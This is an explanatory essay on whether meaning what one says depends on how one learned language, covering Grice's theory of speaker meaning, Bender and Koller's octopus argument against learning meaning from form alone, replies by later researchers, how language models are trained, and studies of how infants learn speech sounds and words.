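# Does meaning what you say depend on how you learned the language?

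## What would it mean for meaning to depend on how language was learned?

Most people learn to speak from other people, surrounded by things they can see and touch as others talk about them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, gets most of its skill with language by predicting text. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about whether this difference matters in itself. Some defend an acquisition requirement, the view that a speaker cannot mean anything, or think thoughts with any content, unless it acquired its language in a certain way. Others hold that only the speaker's present abilities and surroundings count, and that the past matters only through its effects on the present.

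Four speakers might each produce the sentence "The kettle is hot". A small child says it to her brother as he reaches across the stove. A Hungarian woman who learned all her English from books says it. An exact duplicate of an English speaker says it moments after coming into existence by accident. A language model with a camera in the kitchen prints it on a screen. The sentence might be true in all four cases, and any of the speakers might keep the brother from burning his fingers. If some of them mean what they say and others don't, the reason could lie in what they are trying to do, what is going on inside them, the speakers around them, or their past. A child and a language model differ in most of these ways at once, so comparing them directly does little to show which difference matters.

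The word "meaning" adds to the trouble because it covers several things. Linguistic meaning is what a word or sentence means in a language, whoever utters it. Speaker meaning is what a particular speaker means by an utterance on one occasion. A host who says "The kettle is hot" may mean that tea is on its way, but the English sentence doesn't mean that. Speaker meaning can also occur without linguistic meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of someone who answers "How are you feeling?" by pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Mental content is what a belief, intention or other inner state is about, and how it represents that thing as being. The child's belief is about the kettle and represents it as hot, and she could have had that belief without saying anything.

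History might matter to one of these and not to the others. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a chatbot that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They argue that the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, and they set aside the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital. On their view, linguistic meaning requires so little that a system without a mind can produce it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs, and thinks a model could fail by the former and still produce meaningful text. But Stone and Stojnić also report a long tradition that ties meaningful language to the speaker's intentions, on which a speaker with no intention to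 communicate produces no meaningful language.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

That tradition starts with the British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957). Grice begins by putting one use of "mean" aside. If those spots mean measles, then the patient has measles; nobody can add "but he hasn't got it". Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in another way, since the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice wanted to explain this second, "nonnatural" kind, and above all what it is for a person to mean something on an occasion. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends

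1. the utterance to produce some effect in an audience, for example a belief;
2. the audience to recognise that intention;
3. this recognition to play a part in producing the effect.

"Utterance" here includes gestures and drawings. Later writers call this kind of layered intention a communicative intention. The child at the stove has one if she wants her brother to believe that the kettle is hot, wants him to see that she is trying to tell him so, and expects him to believe it partly because she is telling him.

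Each clause excludes a kind of case. A spontaneous frown fails clause 1 because the frowner isn't trying to get anything across, though an onlooker may well gather that he is displeased. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder meets clause 1, since he wants the detective to form a belief, but he fails clause 2 because the scheme works only if the detective does not see that intention. For clause 3, Grice imagines showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. He may openly intend Mr X to draw the conclusion, but Mr X would have drawn it even if he had found the photograph by accident, so it doesn't depend on his recognising the intention. If Grice instead draws a picture of the same scene and hands it over, it proves nothing unless Mr X takes him to be informing and not doodling. The drawing meets all the clauses, and Grice counts it as a case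 of meaning something.

Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause a response. Suppose a man blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is intended to make him blush. Grice thinks the grunt does not mean anything, because recognising the intention only causes the blush. The same pattern applies to orders. A policeman means something when he waves a car down, but not when he stops it by standing in its way.

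The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists well-known counterexamples to clause 1, including an examination candidate who tells the teacher the date of the Battle of Waterloo, which the teacher already knows, a diarist with no audience, and a station announcer who doesn't care whether anybody believes the timetable. All three seem to mean something, so clause 1 is probably too strict as an account of all meaning. But these objections concern audiences, not how the speaker learned to talk.

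Grice's clauses describe what a speaker intends at the time of speaking and don't mention the speaker's past. Grice left the past out deliberately, because he knew of a theory that included it. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson had explained a sign's meaning by its tendency to produce attitudes in hearers and to result from attitudes in speakers, where these tendencies depend on "an elaborate process of conditioning attending the use of the sign in communication". Grice objected that people have learned to infer from a man's putting on a tail coat that he is going to a dance, yet putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance. If Stevenson replies that the conditioning has to come from use *in communication*, he presupposes the meaning he set out to explain.

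This is a good argument that learned association is not enough for meaning, but it does not show that learning is unnecessary. Someone who believes in an acquisition requirement can accept all of Grice's clauses. Grice explains speaker meaning in terms of states such as intending, believing and recognising, without explaining how a state comes to be an intention, or to be about kettles. Perhaps nothing inside a speaker counts as a belief about kettles unless it has the right history. If so, speaker meaning depends on history because mental content does, and much of the dispute over whether language models mean what they say is a dispute about mental content.

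### Four claims about history

People who think that learning history matters may have different claims in mind. The developmental claim is about what a given kind of learner needs to acquire language, for example that human infants need conversation. Psychologists can investigate it by studying infants. The constitutive claim is about what meaning consists in. If it is true, a speaker with the wrong history means nothing, however well it behaves, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery if the bank did not issue it.

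On the evidential claim, a speaker's history gives us reason to believe or doubt that they mean something. Grice uses history this way in passing. He observes that we take people to intend what others normally convey by the same words unless we have good reason to think otherwise, for example, that the speaker never knew the general usage. Here he treats the speaker's past only as evidence of a present intention.

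The remaining claim, a rival to the constitutive one, is that meaning what you say depends on how the utterance is produced now. Grindrod, adapting an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, imagines an ant that crawls over a beach and happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not used the sentence, because nothing in the ant that guided the line had anything to do with Nero. We can see this without knowing the ant's past. Someone who holds this view can still accept that infants need conversation to learn a language, and that a speaker's past is often a useful clue to whether they mean what they say.

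The case of the Hungarian reader shows that the developmental, constitutive and evidential claims do not entail one another. If the history in question is conversation in the language one speaks, she lacks that history for English.

Suppose that no infant ever learns to talk without conversation. It doesn't follow that someone who learned the language from books means nothing by "The kettle is hot", because she may have gained the same ability in a way that infants can't. Nor does it follow that learning from books is a reason to doubt that she means what she says, once she has talked sensibly about kettles for an hour. So the developmental claim doesn't settle either of the other two claims.

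Or suppose that a stranger has heard her say only the one sentence and then finds out how she learned English. He has some reason to wonder whether she has mixed up "kettle" and "teapot". That is enough to make the evidential claim true of her, even though adults may learn English well from books and a few more sentences might remove his doubt.

Suppose instead that the constitutive claim is true, and nobody means anything without having conversed. Then she means nothing. She could all the same have learned to produce English, and to respond to it, without a fault, so the developmental claim may be false if "acquiring language" stands for acquiring those abilities. (If it stands for coming to mean things, the developmental claim follows trivially.)

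The step from the constitutive to the evidential claim is the hardest to block. Someone who accepts a constitutive requirement, and finds out that a speaker has not met it, has a decisive reason to doubt that the speaker means what they say. But a requirement does not help to distinguish between speakers who all meet it. If meaning required only that a speaker had learned *something*, the child, the Hungarian reader and a parrot would all qualify, and their having learned would be no reason to credit the child over the parrot.

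Facts about how children learn language do not by themselves establish what a language model cannot mean. An argument from one to the other also needs a premise about meaning.

### Which history, and how to test for it

"The right history" is so far a blank. The main candidates to fill it are these:

- Perception of the things talked about. The speaker learned "kettle" partly by seeing, hearing or touching kettles. This cannot hold for every word, or nobody could talk about Julius Caesar.
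- Joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing, each aware that the other is doing so. A father and his daughter both look at the kettle, and at each other, while he says "hot".
- Correction by others. Somebody put the speaker right when she called the teapot a kettle, and so gave her a standard other than her own inclination.
- Membership of a community. The speaker got the word from people who already used it, and uses it with whatever meaning it has for them.
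- Any learning at all. This is the weakest candidate, and of the four speakers in the kitchen only the duplicate fails it.

The case of the Hungarian reader shows why these requirements need to be stated precisely. She had plenty of joint attention and correction as a child, all of it in Hungarian. If a speaker needs such a history only once in a lifetime, hers also counts for English. If a speaker needs it again for each language, she doesn't mean what she says in English, which is hard to believe of someone who can order a kettle by post and complain when the wrong one arrives. A defender of the requirement will therefore probably want the once-in-a-lifetime version, but must then explain what exactly carries over to the new language and why it could not have been acquired another way.

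We can test a constitutive claim about any of these, at least in thought, by holding the speaker's present state and surroundings fixed, varying only the history, and asking whether meaning changes. If it does, history is part of what meaning consists in. Otherwise, history matters at most as a cause of the speaker's present state or as evidence about it. Comparing the child with the language model isn't such a test, because they also differ now in body, memory and much else. The duplicate and its original are much more alike in their present state, which is why philosophers use such a far-fetched example.

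The test also has to keep the speaker's surroundings fixed, because if history and surroundings both changed, nobody could tell which had made the difference. As Grindrod points out, many theories hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, so looking inside an artificial system may not settle whether its words mean anything. The community requirement is hard to test because it could be about surroundings or history. Living now among people who call kettles "kettles" is part of a speaker's surroundings, which the test keeps fixed, but having learned the word from those people is part of the speaker's history. Anyone who thinks that community matters has to decide which of these makes the difference.

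No laboratory can run the test exactly, because speakers with different pasts nearly always differ in the present too. Instead, we describe a case and judge it, and we may reach one judgement about linguistic meaning and another about speaker meaning or mental content.

### How a language model learns

A language model has a history too, and it involves more than predicting text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual stages. Developers begin with a network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random. In pretraining, they feed it text in small pieces called tokens, and at each position the network assigns probabilities to what might come next. They then adjust the parameters, Θ, to raise the sum of log P(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁; Θ), where *u*ᵢ is the token that actually came next and *k* is the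 number of earlier tokens the network takes into account. Whatever the network predicted, it receives the real token before moving to the next position. This continues for up to trillions of tokens, which need not all be text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), all five models in that family were pretrained on web documents, code and images, and three were also pretrained on audio. One of them takes in raw image patches, 48 pixels square, and 40-millisecond slices of sound, and maps both into the same numerical space as its words.

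Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the model first trains on examples, such as instructions with good answers. Human raters or another model then compare its answers, and training moves it towards the preferred ones. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the model may simply receive +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports post-training aimed at making the model an assistant that acts on a written set of values, and mentions paid workers who help by choosing between responses. In *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), a model that searches for information in text and images first imitates successful searches, then improves its strategy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. During the imitation stage, the developers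 score only the tokens the model has to produce itself, not what the search tools return, so it learns which move to make next but isn't trained to predict what a web page will contain. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finished model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training doing little more than making that knowledge easier to use.

Some of this resembles the candidate requirements. Photographs of kettles provide a kind of contact with kettles, a rater who prefers one answer to another is doing something like correcting, and the text comes from a community of speakers. Joint attention is harder to find. Whether these similarities are enough depends on why anyone thought perception or correction mattered. Those reasons are easiest to see in the case of a system trained only on text, without photographs or raters, which the linguists Emily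 Bender and Alexander Koller made famous.

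## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system with only form to learn from cannot learn meaning, however good a learner it is. They thought we can know this a priori, by considering what form and meaning are. They were responding to claims, which they regarded as hype, that early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understood" text.

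Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone could use *e* to convey. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, a bank balance or a purely imaginary world. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Conventional, or linguistic, meaning is a different relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with standing meanings, which stay constant across uses. A hearer who knows English gets from the words to the standing meaning, and then has to work out the intent from what she knows of the speaker and the situation, so M also involves speaker meaning.

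From these definitions they argue roughly as follows:

1. Both relations connect expressions with something outside language.
2. A system with only form to learn from receives expressions and nothing else.
3. To a learner that doesn't already know the language, expressions alone carry no information about what they are paired with.
4. So such a system can learn neither relation, and a language model, which only learns to predict text, is such a system.

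Premise 2 is true by definition. Most of the replies attack premise 3, and some attack premise 1.

Bender and Koller's argument is about which routes lead to knowledge of a language. Even if it works, it doesn't establish the constitutive claim that a speaker with the wrong history means nothing. Suppose an accident gave a network exactly the inner connections it would have had after growing up around kettles. The premises don't imply that this network would mean nothing by "kettle". Their conclusion is closer to a developmental claim, extended from infants to every possible learner.

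### The octopus, the code and the photographs

In the argument's famous thought experiment, A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. The question is whether A will notice.

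Bender and Koller think that whether O can fool A depends on what she wants to talk about. If she sends the usual notes about her day, he will probably get away with it, since such chat is mostly social and his replies only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O can't try it out because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He has noticed that B tends to answer similar-looking messages with praise, so he sends praise. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller think this is only because she makes sense of his reply herself. Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to defend herself. They say O is lost here, because he would need to connect "stick" and "bear" with sticks and bears.

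Bender and Koller also give two examples without the octopus. In the first, a model trains only on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler (the program that makes code runnable) and no sample inputs and outputs. We then ask it to run a program and tell us the result. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. We then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. They agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and their point is that the unfairness comes from what the training data leave out.

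All these cases support the argument from missing signal, which is that the learner can't learn the pairing because its data contain too little information about one side of it. Bender and Koller also argue that, on their reading of the research, children learn language through interaction and joint attention and don't pick it up from television or radio, so we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form either. This argument is much weaker. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model's training text contains. What children fail to learn from a little speech is a poor guide to what a very different learner could learn from far more text. One could reply that quantity doesn't help if the signal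 is zero, but that reply relies entirely on the argument from missing signal.

### What the concessions give away

Bender and Koller exempt some systems from their argument, including those trained on reading-comprehension data, which consist of passages with questions and correct answers. Such data specify relations of meaning between pieces of text, so a good enough learner might pick up some aspects of meaning from them. GitHub also has many unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

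By that standard, a chatbot that has had post-training falls outside Bender and Koller's argument, which, as stated, applies at most to a model that has had only pretraining, and only on text. Instructions paired with good answers are much like reading-comprehension data. When a rater prefers one reply to another, the model gets some indication, however crude, of what the person asking wanted. When a model is rewarded because its program ran correctly, it learns something about what code does, information that was missing from the Java case. This doesn't show that post-training supplies everything Bender and Koller thought was missing. A preference between two answers about bears, for example, gives the model no contact with bears.

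It may not apply even there. The web contains comprehension exercises with answer keys and code with unit tests, all of which is text. If this material counts as more than form, hardly any model trained on the web was trained on form alone. If it counts as form, premise 3 is false, because form then carries some information about meaning.

Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, illustrates this with Java. Programmers often write lines beginning "assertEquals(f(x),", followed by the value that the function f should return for x. For a model that predicts the next token, completing such a line means working out what f returns, and the model doesn't have to be taught to treat the line specially. Code also contains weaker clues. For example, programs nearly always pick items from a list by a whole number within the list's length, and a clever learner might use such regularities to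 work out how Java does arithmetic. But Michael notes that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are systematically skewed, a learner that can't run code may be unable to separate their habits from the behaviour of Java.

His other example is about colour. Suppose that O, still underwater, has learned how all the colour words are arranged from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. He follows the cable ashore, and A shows him what "light", "warm", "saturated" and their opposites look like. He can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned what the word means partly underwater and partly on land. If so, "no meaning from form" was too strong, and the interesting question is how little grounding outside language a learner needs. In an online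 discussion that Michael quotes, Bender agreed that a learner with some grounding outside language could in principle learn a lot from its structure.

Some of what a learner needs to get from text to meaning might be innate. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a teaching note, asks students to explain why an octopus with no preference for simple theories would face a practically infinite number of theories about what A and B are discussing. Every learner has some such preference, and Michael suggests that the octopus's could be in its DNA. If that counts as "grounding", it would be odd to say that language models have none, since their design also gives them biases from the start.

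### A theorem about learning from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the question about unit tests into mathematics. Each expression *e* has a value ⟦*e* | κ⟧ in a context κ, the text around it. The learner never sees these values and can only ask an "assertion oracle" whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner emulates the language if it can give each expression a representation μ(*e*) such that a separate procedure, with no access to the oracle, can tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there. Merrill and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur.

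In a language of sums, written with numerals and a plus sign, the learner goes through all the strings in a fixed order that begins, say, with the numerals 0 to 8. To represent 2+2, it asks the oracle whether 2+2 has the same value as 0, then 1, and so on. The first yes comes at 4, the fifth string, so the learner labels 2+2 "fifth". It gives 1+3 the same label, and it labels 2+6 "ninth" because that search stops at 8. Two sums get the same label exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list.

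This is a real achievement for a learner that never sees a value, but the learner has found out only which expressions go together, not which numbers they stand for. Imagine a community in which every numeral names twice the usual number, so that "2" names four and "4" names eight, while "+" still stands for addition. The same equations would be true there, though "2+2=4" would mean that four and four make eight. The oracle would give the same answers, and the learner would write down the same labels. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is a matter of which things in the world words pick out, a system without grounding doesn't have it. They aim their theorem at the further claim that such a system couldn't even emulate understanding.

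It also makes generous assumptions. The oracle answers any question truthfully, whereas text contains only what people happened to write, some of it false. Strong transparency rules out variables and pronouns, and English also violates it in subtler ways. For example, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, yet Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is.

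Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be impossible without strong transparency. Their example is a family of programs that check whether a number *n* is smaller than a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out whether the check comes out true for every *n*. If the oracle answers yes for *n* = 10, *n* = 1,000,000 and every other number the learner tries, *m* could be infinite or just larger than all of them, so no finite number of yes answers can settle the question. Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. But the obstacle is that the evidence is finite, and a learner who could run the programs and watch the results would face it too.

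Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the positive result on real networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained two small models from scratch on 819 million sequences equating logical formulas, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T and F stand for true and false. Neither symbol appeared alone on one side, so no equation directly stated a formula's value. They then gave the models new formulas and checked whether the models gave T or F the higher probability in a gap on the other side of the equation, for instance in (T ∧ \_). The models chose correctly 97% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a related test on one of the models, performance was at chance unless the training data also included trivial equations such as *a* = *a*. When Wu and colleagues changed the language so that some negations altered the value of symbols elsewhere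 in the formula, the model that processes text from left to right dropped to 91% on average, with large differences between question formats, and the other dropped to chance.

Ordinary prose also contains some of this information. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a model's predictions about which sentences occur together can be used to identify which sentences entail which, well above chance. However, the test had to run in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The theory assumes that writers avoid redundancy, but real writers are more redundant than that.

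### Does meaning need something outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) criticise premise 1 in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They point out that people can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion or a perpetual motion machine. Seeing examples of postage stamps also doesn't settle what counts as one, because a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, if ants were intelligent, be a smell. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, on which the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. Reference is an optional part of that role. They think text is good evidence of conceptual roles because conceptual roles produced the text, much as one can build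 a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

Bender and Koller can answer the accordion example because they only require something outside language, which may be imaginary. The stamp example is harder for them. But conceptual role theory has a difficulty too. If each concept gets its meaning from the others, the whole network might fit more than one subject matter, as in the example of the doubled numbers. Piantadosi and Hill think the right relations between concepts let you determine what they refer to, but in the language of sums they didn't. English has vastly more structure, which makes a second good fit much less likely, though nobody has shown that it's impossible.

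Piantadosi and Hill hold that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data, its design or the task it trained on, only from how its inner states relate to one another. If this kind of conceptual role theory is right, having learned the language in a particular way is no part of what it is to mean what you say.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, also argues for examining a model's internals, because its performance is weak evidence of its underlying competence until we know which representations and processes produce it. Bender and Koller had anticipated a similar argument, and replied that networks' inner states capture similarity of meaning, which is only a weak reflection of meaning itself. Some of the studies Pavlick describes found more than similarity. In one, researchers edited a model so that it treated Pierre Curie's field as medicine,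 and its predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. This is some evidence of an inner state that other inferences depend on, as they would on a belief, but it doesn't show what makes the state about Curie. Pavlick's case is also limited on the question of learning, because she compares trained models with adult speakers and says outright that children don't learn as models do.

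The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could be meaningful if they connect only with other symbols, and called this the symbol grounding problem. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) argues that the problem arises only if we assume that words get their meaning by corresponding to things, or that a mind works by manipulating inner symbols, a "language of thought". He prefers a pragmatist theory, in which there is no gap between words and the world to close. "This is a dog" means something because a community has norms about when one may say it. Those norms leave patterns in text, and a language model can infer the norms from them.

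But working out a community's norms is different from being subject to them. Someone could learn the rules of chess from printed games without ever playing a game in which anyone was entitled to call their move illegal. Gubelmann leaves open whether language models understand meaning. His case against inner symbols is fragile, because it relies partly on evidence that models are bad at systematic inference. A year later, Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, credited them with human-level or better performance at recognising when one text follows from another. Gubelmann says he would have to reconsider if research found decisive reasons to posit such symbols.

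### Which predictions failed

Bender and Koller's most definite prediction, which was about arithmetic, proved wrong almost immediately. GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the task was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, and that it got the sums right. Wu and colleagues' logic models are also evidence against the prediction. Today's chatbots do much harder mathematics, but they are weaker evidence because they have had post-training and many have trained on images.

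With some coaxing, GPT-3 also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael gives this little weight, because GPT-3 could have been partly reproducing the sort of advice that national parks publish, and the bear was meant to stand for a situation that O had never come across. The bear is a bad test in any case. Gubelmann notes that few people would be any help to A, and we don't conclude that the rest don't understand English. He also imagines two more islanders, C and D, who are expert bear fighters and talk about nothing else. If O had tapped their cable too, he could have given A excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick.

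Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in each language, with no translations to connect them. Bender and Koller wrote that it would seem to contradict their view if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from translations. They would conclude instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding what the sentences mean. Søgaard draws a different conclusion from this kind of work. In a model's internal map of English, "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "bus", and in a map of German, "Hund" is closer to "Wolf" than to "Bus". With enough words, the two maps are so alike that a program can align them and use the matches to make a dictionary. Søgaard argues that this couldn't happen if models learned only grammar, or only how words relate to other words.

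A dictionary links words only to other words, and Søgaard calls what these models have "weak" reference because it links one representation with another and not with the world itself. The same method is more relevant to the unlabelled photographs. Søgaard reports similarities between language models and vision models, and Xie and Alanwar report that the distances between things become more alike in the two kinds of model as both get larger. If the similarity were close enough, a system could match "dog" to pictures of dogs without captions. Some of the matching that Søgaard cites needs a little labelled data, so this isn't a refutation, but the task no longer looks ridiculous.

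These examples rest on a more general prediction that a system which learned only from form would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test. As Michael says, this is a very weak claim. No list of successes could refute it, because there might always be a more sensitive test.

### Contact and intention

The argument has held up in one respect, which is that O can't pick out a coconut when he first comes out of the sea, and none of the replies gives him a way to do it without some contact with coconuts or with things he can relate them to. Xie and Alanwar put this in terms of a codebook. Text contains the entries and the relations between them, while the perceptual content comes from the user's senses. *Language writ large* (2025) likewise holds that ChatGPT has none of the sensory and bodily connection that ties people's words to things, and suggests that constraints inherent in language at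 scale may explain why it still does so well.

Lacking some perceptual content is compatible with meaning a great deal, however. Xie and Alanwar mention people born blind, whose knowledge of what animals look like agrees with sighted people's on most points and differs on colour. Nor does the missing contact have to come from learning a language in the usual way. In Michael's story O gets his foothold last, after he has learned everything else, and Michael argues that for a perfect learner the order makes no difference. A camera fitted after training might do as well as a childhood. (Others would say that O's "coconut" refers to coconuts already, because he got the word from A and B.)

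O can have intentions even if he can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a pairing of expressions with intents, and O can't learn which intents go with other people's expressions. A tourist in Budapest who knows no Hungarian is in the same position, and she still has plenty of intentions. O wants company, and he intends to make A believe that he is B. That isn't a communicative intention, because his plan works only if A doesn't see through it, just as Grice's man with the handkerchief needs the detective not to see through his. The intention behind O's message praising the catapult may be closer to a communicative one. Suppose he has noticed that such messages keep A talking, and he wants her to feel encouraged because she sees that he is trying to encourage her. Then he arguably satisfies Grice's clauses without knowing what any English word means.

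The octopus still can't intend A to believe that her rope is too short if he has no way of thinking about rope. But his problem is that he lacks the thought. An octopus who had played with the ropes on sunken ships might have the thought and lack only the word for it.

Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two senses in which a language model might intend something. Its words might express an inner state that has content, or it might produce them to achieve something. They think large models probably do plan what they say, implicitly, though less well than people do. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about what a learner can find out from text. O has goals because Bender and Koller wrote them into the story. Neither a story about a language model nor the fact that it learned from text can settle whether it has goals.

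## Do children need conversation to learn a language?

Bender and Koller supported their case with research suggesting that children don't learn a language from television or radio. Most of that research measures something much smaller than a language. Psychologists use "language learning" to describe a nine-month-old hearing the difference between two consonants, a toddler connecting a word with a toy, and a ten-year-old talking in sentences. Conversation could be vital to one of these and matter little to another. "Conversation" is also vague, since a child may take part in one or just listen to other people talk.

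An often-cited piece of evidence that children need conversation to learn a language is a remark by Snow and colleagues in *Mothers' Speech in Three Social Classes* (1976) that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German. This is very weak evidence, because the remark was an aside in a study of how Dutch mothers talk to their children, not one of its findings. There is better evidence for the claim.

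### Speech sounds

In their first months, babies can hear differences between consonants in languages they have never heard before. They lose much of this ability between 6 and 12 months. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of a new language could undo the loss, and whether it mattered how the babies heard it.

The subjects were nine-month-old Americans from homes where everyone spoke only English. Over four weeks, one group attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which native speakers of Mandarin read to them and played with toys, often making eye contact and using the babies' names. A control group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards each baby heard one Mandarin syllable repeatedly, and learned that turning its head when the syllable changed to another would make a toy bear start drumming. English lacks the consonants that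 distinguish the two syllables. The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the control group 56.7%, where guessing would score 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

Two more groups got the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, one with picture and sound, the other with sound alone. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, although the recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions (about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000).

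The result is striking, but the groups were small, with only ten babies completing both the live Mandarin sessions and the test. The recordings may also have been dull. On a five-point scale of attention, the babies averaged 3.5 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with the sound alone. Kuhl and colleagues note that the babies who watched the video paid more attention than those who only heard the sound, but learned no more. This is weak evidence that boredom isn't the whole explanation, though perhaps a baby has to reach a certain level of attention before it learns anything.

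A later experiment by Kuhl and two other researchers makes that kind of explanation more plausible. *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (UConn Today, 2018) describes how 31 nine-month-olds watched language videos that they could start by touching a screen, either alone or with another baby. Recordings of brain activity showed that the babies with a partner processed the speech sounds more maturely, and those who got new partners more often did better. Viewing time didn't explain the difference. The second baby couldn't teach the language or show what its speakers meant. Kuhl's explanation is that a companion increases arousal, which increases learning. If that is right, company can help by keeping the learner alert, without providing any information that a recording lacks.

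The timing of responses sometimes matters too. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers responded to their nine-month-olds' babbling with particular kinds of sound. This was a little like a conversation without words, because mother and baby took turns. The babies began to babble in the same patterns as their mothers' sounds, but not when they heard recordings of the responses that were out of step with what they were doing.

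None of these babies had to understand anything. A baby who can tell two Mandarin consonants apart may not know a word of Mandarin.

### Tomasello's theory of word learning

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has an influential theory of why children need other people to learn what words mean. It starts from the idea that infants begin to cooperate at around 9 to 12 months in a way that other apes don't (Forgács, 2024, *Meaning as mentalization*). They can share a goal and joint attention with another person, and this common ground lets them understand what that person is pointing at and why. Before they can talk, they can make requests, inform people of things and share an interest in something.

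Kissine (2021), in *Autism, constructionism, and nativism*, quotes Tomasello's example of a girl whose father exclaims, "Look! A clown!" To her, these are just funny noises. To learn from them, she has to work out that her father intends her to share his attention to the clown. Once she understands that he used the word for this purpose, she can use it the same way with somebody else. Without some such guidance, she couldn't tell whether "clown" referred to the man, his red nose or the tent behind him.

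If Tomasello is right, children first recognise communicative intentions and then use them to learn words. That would give a reason for the developmental claim, since a child who couldn't tell what speakers were trying to do couldn't start learning words, however much speech she heard.

Dare Baldwin's experiments are some of the best evidence that infants use a speaker's attention to learn what a word refers to. In *Infants' Reliance on a Social Criterion for Establishing Word-Object Relations* (Baldwin et al., 1996), infants heard a new word while they were examining a new toy. The speaker either sat in view, looking at the same toy, or spoke from behind a screen. The word and the toy were paired equally often in both conditions, so infants who only tracked which things occur together should have learned equally well in both. But infants of 18 to 20 months reliably connected the word with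 the toy only if they had seen the speaker attending to it.

In an earlier experiment by Baldwin with 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months, the experimenter sometimes looked at and named a different toy from the one the infant was looking at. The infants did not attach the word to the toy they were looking at. Attaching it to the right toy is harder. *Connecting Words to Objects*, from I-LABS, a research institute at the University of Washington, reports that only the older infants did this in a similar test, and that the ability appears at about 18 months.

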